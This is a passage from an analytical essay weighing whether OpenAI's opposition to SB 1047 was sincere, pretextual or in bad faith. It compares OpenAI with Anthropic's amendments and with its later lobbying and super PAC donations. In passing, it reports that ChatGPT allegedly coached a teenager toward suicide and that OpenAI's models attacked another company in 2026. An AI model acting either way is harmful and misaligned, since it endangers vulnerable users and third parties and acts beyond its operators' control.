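- Position gap: the company says one thing about regulation in public and asks lawmakers for another. Anyone can find a gap by comparing two documents.
- Inconsistency: the company's reasons for one position rule out the other. A critic needs the same documents, and has to check that nothing relevant changed between them.
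- Hypocrisy: the company takes credit for a standard it does not intend to meet. Falling short is not enough, because people also fail to meet standards they believe in.
- Pretext: the company gives one reason for its position and acts on another. The best evidence is an internal record of the real reason. Failing that, years of conduct may fit another reason better than the stated one.
- Bad faith: the company says what it knows to be false, or pretends to negotiate, in order to mislead. A critic has to show what particular people knew and wanted.

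Kwon's August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 was inconsistent with Altman's call for a licensing agency, as was Kwon's complaint that the bill would slow innovation. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo went further and questioned the company's good faith, though neither had inside knowledge of OpenAI's lobbying.

A lobbyist can use an argument as a pretext without acting in bad faith. He may believe it and still care more about another argument, which he leaves out because it would persuade nobody.

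### The contrast with Anthropic

The former employees' main evidence of bad faith was that Anthropic had responded constructively to the same bill. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). It promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes it listed, but did not commit to a position if the Legislature made only some of them.

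Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product, so a state agency that had never built such a model could easily demand the wrong precautions. Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own plans. The state would step in before any harm only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or made false statements, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

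| Anthropic's request | Did Wiener make the change? |
|---|---|
| Drop the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Have courts consider a safety plan's quality when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Have companies publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the state | Yes, but the Attorney General could see the original |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
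| Exempt fine-tuning below $10 million, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if higher | Partly; the floor was $10 million |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly; court orders remained possible |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing | No |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the plan | No |
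| Remove the catch-all clause on comparable harms | No |

On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) now thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the audits might bring back enforcement before harm occurred, because a state agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge compliance with vague duties such as reasonable care.

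Kwon and Amodei dated their letters the same day, and both discussed whether the federal government should handle these risks. Amodei agreed that in theory they "might be best handled at the federal level", but he feared that Congress would not act in time. He also suggested that California could use guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which would address much of Kwon's concern about scarce expertise.

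Anthropic's example suggests that cost alone did not force OpenAI to oppose the bill, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith. The two companies may have honestly disagreed about how long to wait for Congress. A company that thinks states should not regulate frontier safety also has few amendments to request, apart from a clause ending the state law once a federal one passes. OpenAI's failure to criticise the bill's wording is therefore as consistent with a sincere preference for federal rules as with the former employees' suspicion.

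Anthropic was also looking after its own interests. Several of its requests would have made the law easier for it to comply with, and one would have narrowed the whistleblower protection that Saunders and Kokotajlo put near the top of their letter. They very probably disagreed with that change. They also overstated Anthropic's confidence by quoting its view that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden" without the preceding word "likely". SB 53 later gave companies 15 days to report most incidents and protected a smaller group of employees, so California moved toward Anthropic's position on both points.

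### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Musk

Most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Microsoft and Meta also sent long letters. All three said little about the whistleblower protections.

Meta made the more specific case. It gives away its Llama models for others to build on, and it feared the law would make developers responsible for whatever people did with such models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that in June 2024 Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Kevin McKinley, Meta's California policy lead, called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red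 line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

Meta at least objected to the bill's requirements, and Wiener could respond by amending them. He could do little about Kwon's main objection except withdraw the bill.

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though it might have bound his own company, xAI, which was also building large models. But he had urged AI regulation for years and was suing OpenAI at the time, so his support is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

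Some employees of companies that opposed the bill disagreed with their employers. On September 9, 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies published a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for those companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms. Axios reported around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. Thirty-seven signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and the head of legal at xAI.

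The 15 OpenAI employees publicly disagreed with their employer, and they knew the work the bill would have required. Kwon never claimed that the bill's duties were impractical; if he had, their signatures would count heavily against that claim. They were also a small part of OpenAI's staff, and the statement does not address why the company's leaders opposed the bill.

### What OpenAI did in private

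OpenAI may have asked for amendments during the months of contact with Wiener's staff that Kwon mentioned in OpenAI's opposition letter. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Wiener said the August amendments addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", and OpenAI may have been among them.

Amodei told Newsom which of Anthropic's requests the Legislature had rejected. If OpenAI had made similar requests, Kwon could have done the same to show that the company had tried to improve the bill. He did not, which suggests that OpenAI never submitted a comparable list, though its staff could have raised problems in conversation.

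OpenAI may also have acted on its warning that the bill would drive business out of California. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation* cites unnamed sources who said the company had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation. If the report is right, the warning was not simply "contrived", the word Saunders and Kokotajlo used for it. But a pause is easy to reverse, and a company trying to pressure lawmakers would want it reported.

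### Leading the Future

In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

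One of Leading the Future's main targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future and another network, Public First, spent $21.3 million for and against him in a congressional primary, which he lost in June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. By then, OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act, but its president had funded a group that worked to defeat Bores.

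OpenAI says the donation was Brockman's own. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, the company said that it did not direct the group and could not see into its operations, and that "[n]o outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Kwon previewed the statement for employees that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

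Some staff saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. About ten days after the statement, Brockman told them on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, although the group had announced a second $25 million. In July, some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's account, and Brockman had said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. But a company's motives are those of the people who run it, and Brockman helps run OpenAI. His donation is some evidence that at least one OpenAI leader wanted less state regulation in 2025, the year the company asked for relief from state rules. It is not evidence of what Kwon or Altman wanted in 2024. Brockman's position seems to have changed since. By October 2026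 he and five other technology executives had signed President Trump's AI safety agreement, which promised independent audits, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網.

### Four explanations

OpenAI's later actions can be used to test why it opposed SB 1047, because different motives would have led to different actions. If it sincerely preferred federal rules, it should have pressed Congress for binding requirements and kept opposing state rules for frontier models. If it mainly feared liability and cost, it should have accepted cheap reporting requirements but fought damages claims and expensive safety work. If it wanted a competitive advantage, it should have opposed rules that slowed it down and supported rules that hurt its rivals more. If its beliefs about risk changed, it should have asked for stricter rules and adopted stricter practices itself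 as the evidence of danger grew.

| What OpenAI did | Federal preference | Liability and cost | Competitive advantage | Changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: proposed a voluntary federal partnership with protection from state rules and liability | Miss | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| August 2025: asked California for an exemption open to any developer with a federal or European agreement | Unclear | Hit | Unclear | Miss |
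| Spring 2026: backed the Illinois bill limiting liability | Miss | Hit | Unclear | Miss |
| 2026: backed compulsory audits in Illinois | Miss | Miss | Unclear | Hit |
| August 2026: asked California to strengthen SB 53 | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| September 2026: asked Congress for mandatory rules | Hit | Miss | Unclear | Hit |
| September 2026: supported a California chatbot law that creates liability | Unclear | Miss | Unclear | Unclear |
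| September 2026: paused some training at its own cost | Unclear | Miss | Miss | Hit |

OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules fits poorly with its conduct in 2025. That year, Chris Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" behind proposals for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). A moratorium can remove state rules without putting federal ones in their place. OpenAI's departures from this preference in 2026 are weaker evidence of bad faith, because by then similar state laws offered another route to a national standard.

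Everything OpenAI did up to the spring of 2026 is consistent with fear of liability and cost. Sunny Gandhi of Encode gave this explanation for the whole industry in August 2024, telling reporters that "liability is alien to tech. That's what they're worried about." OpenAI's support for New York's RAISE Act is also consistent with it, because the state had cut the maximum fine by 90% before OpenAI backed the bill.

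OpenAI's later conduct fits the charge of bad faith much less well. In August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring during training, although it said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The next month it supported Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. OpenAI's support for it is only partial evidence against the charge, because the company had helped to negotiate the law, and lawsuits over chatbots threaten a company less than damages for a catastrophe.

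The argument about competitive advantage became popular after OpenAI's August request. Darren Kimura, who runs the company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He added that the rules might be necessary anyway.

A desire to keep out smaller competitors cannot explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047. If strict rules protect the biggest companies, then OpenAI, Google and Meta all had a reason to support the bill, yet all three opposed it. In 2025 OpenAI was still warning Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Even in 2026, the case that regulation shuts out competitors is limited, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Stricter rules might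 burden a mid-sized rival, but most startups would be exempt.

A subtler version is that OpenAI opposed rules while it hoped to get ahead of its rivals and accepted them once it had paid for the safeguards. That is possible, but a company seeking an advantage could support or oppose almost any rule, depending on the circumstances, so the explanation's fit with OpenAI's behavior should count less in its favor.

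The explanation that OpenAI's leaders changed their beliefs about risk fits best in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, Lehane said that a jump in capabilities had made OpenAI reconsider some bills, and the company accepted delays to its own research. The explanation fits the earlier period less well. Altman proposed licences in 2023, when the models were much weaker, but by March 2025 OpenAI was asking for a voluntary partnership. If beliefs explain both changes, its leaders became less worried as the models improved and then more worried again. The attack also gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible to regulators and investors, whatever its leaders believed.

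No single motive explains OpenAI's position over the whole period. The company probably wanted one set of national rules throughout but cared more about liability and cost until the middle of 2026, when the accident changed its view of the risk and increased the pressure on it. If that is right, Kwon's argument for federal rules was sincere but left out much of OpenAI's reason for opposing the bill, which would make it partly a pretext. This inference is uncertain because it uses later conduct to judge a decision made in August 2024, before a new president changed what a company could expect from Washington. The charge of bad faith has much less support, since nobody has produced evidence that Kwon or Altman knew the argument was false.

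### Records that could settle the question

The most useful record would be any amendments OpenAI proposed to Wiener's staff. A request for the law to expire once Congress acted would support OpenAI's claim that it preferred federal rules, while a request to remove damages would suggest that it was worried about liability. If OpenAI asked for nothing in several months of talks, it either objected to any state law or was not really negotiating.

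OpenAI's California lobbying disclosures would be weaker evidence of its motives than notes of its meetings with members of Congress in 2024 and 2025. California requires companies to report which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not what they asked for. The meeting notes could show whether OpenAI ever asked for binding federal rules while it was telling California to leave regulation to the federal government.

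An outsider would need OpenAI's internal risk assessments from 2024 onward to test whether its leaders' beliefs changed, and whether their worries rose and fell with the company's requests. Only private messages among the people who decided to oppose SB 1047 could show bad faith. Such messages sometimes become public. Altman's 2015 email emerged through Musk's lawsuit, and reporters obtained Brockman's Slack message within months.

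Election spending can be hard to trace even where the law requires disclosure. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

In its June 2026 statement, OpenAI wrote that people should judge its policy views by "what we say and do publicly". For SB 1047, it could make that easier by publishing whatever it sent to Wiener's office. Anthropic's two letters are already public, so anyone can check what it asked for and what it got.
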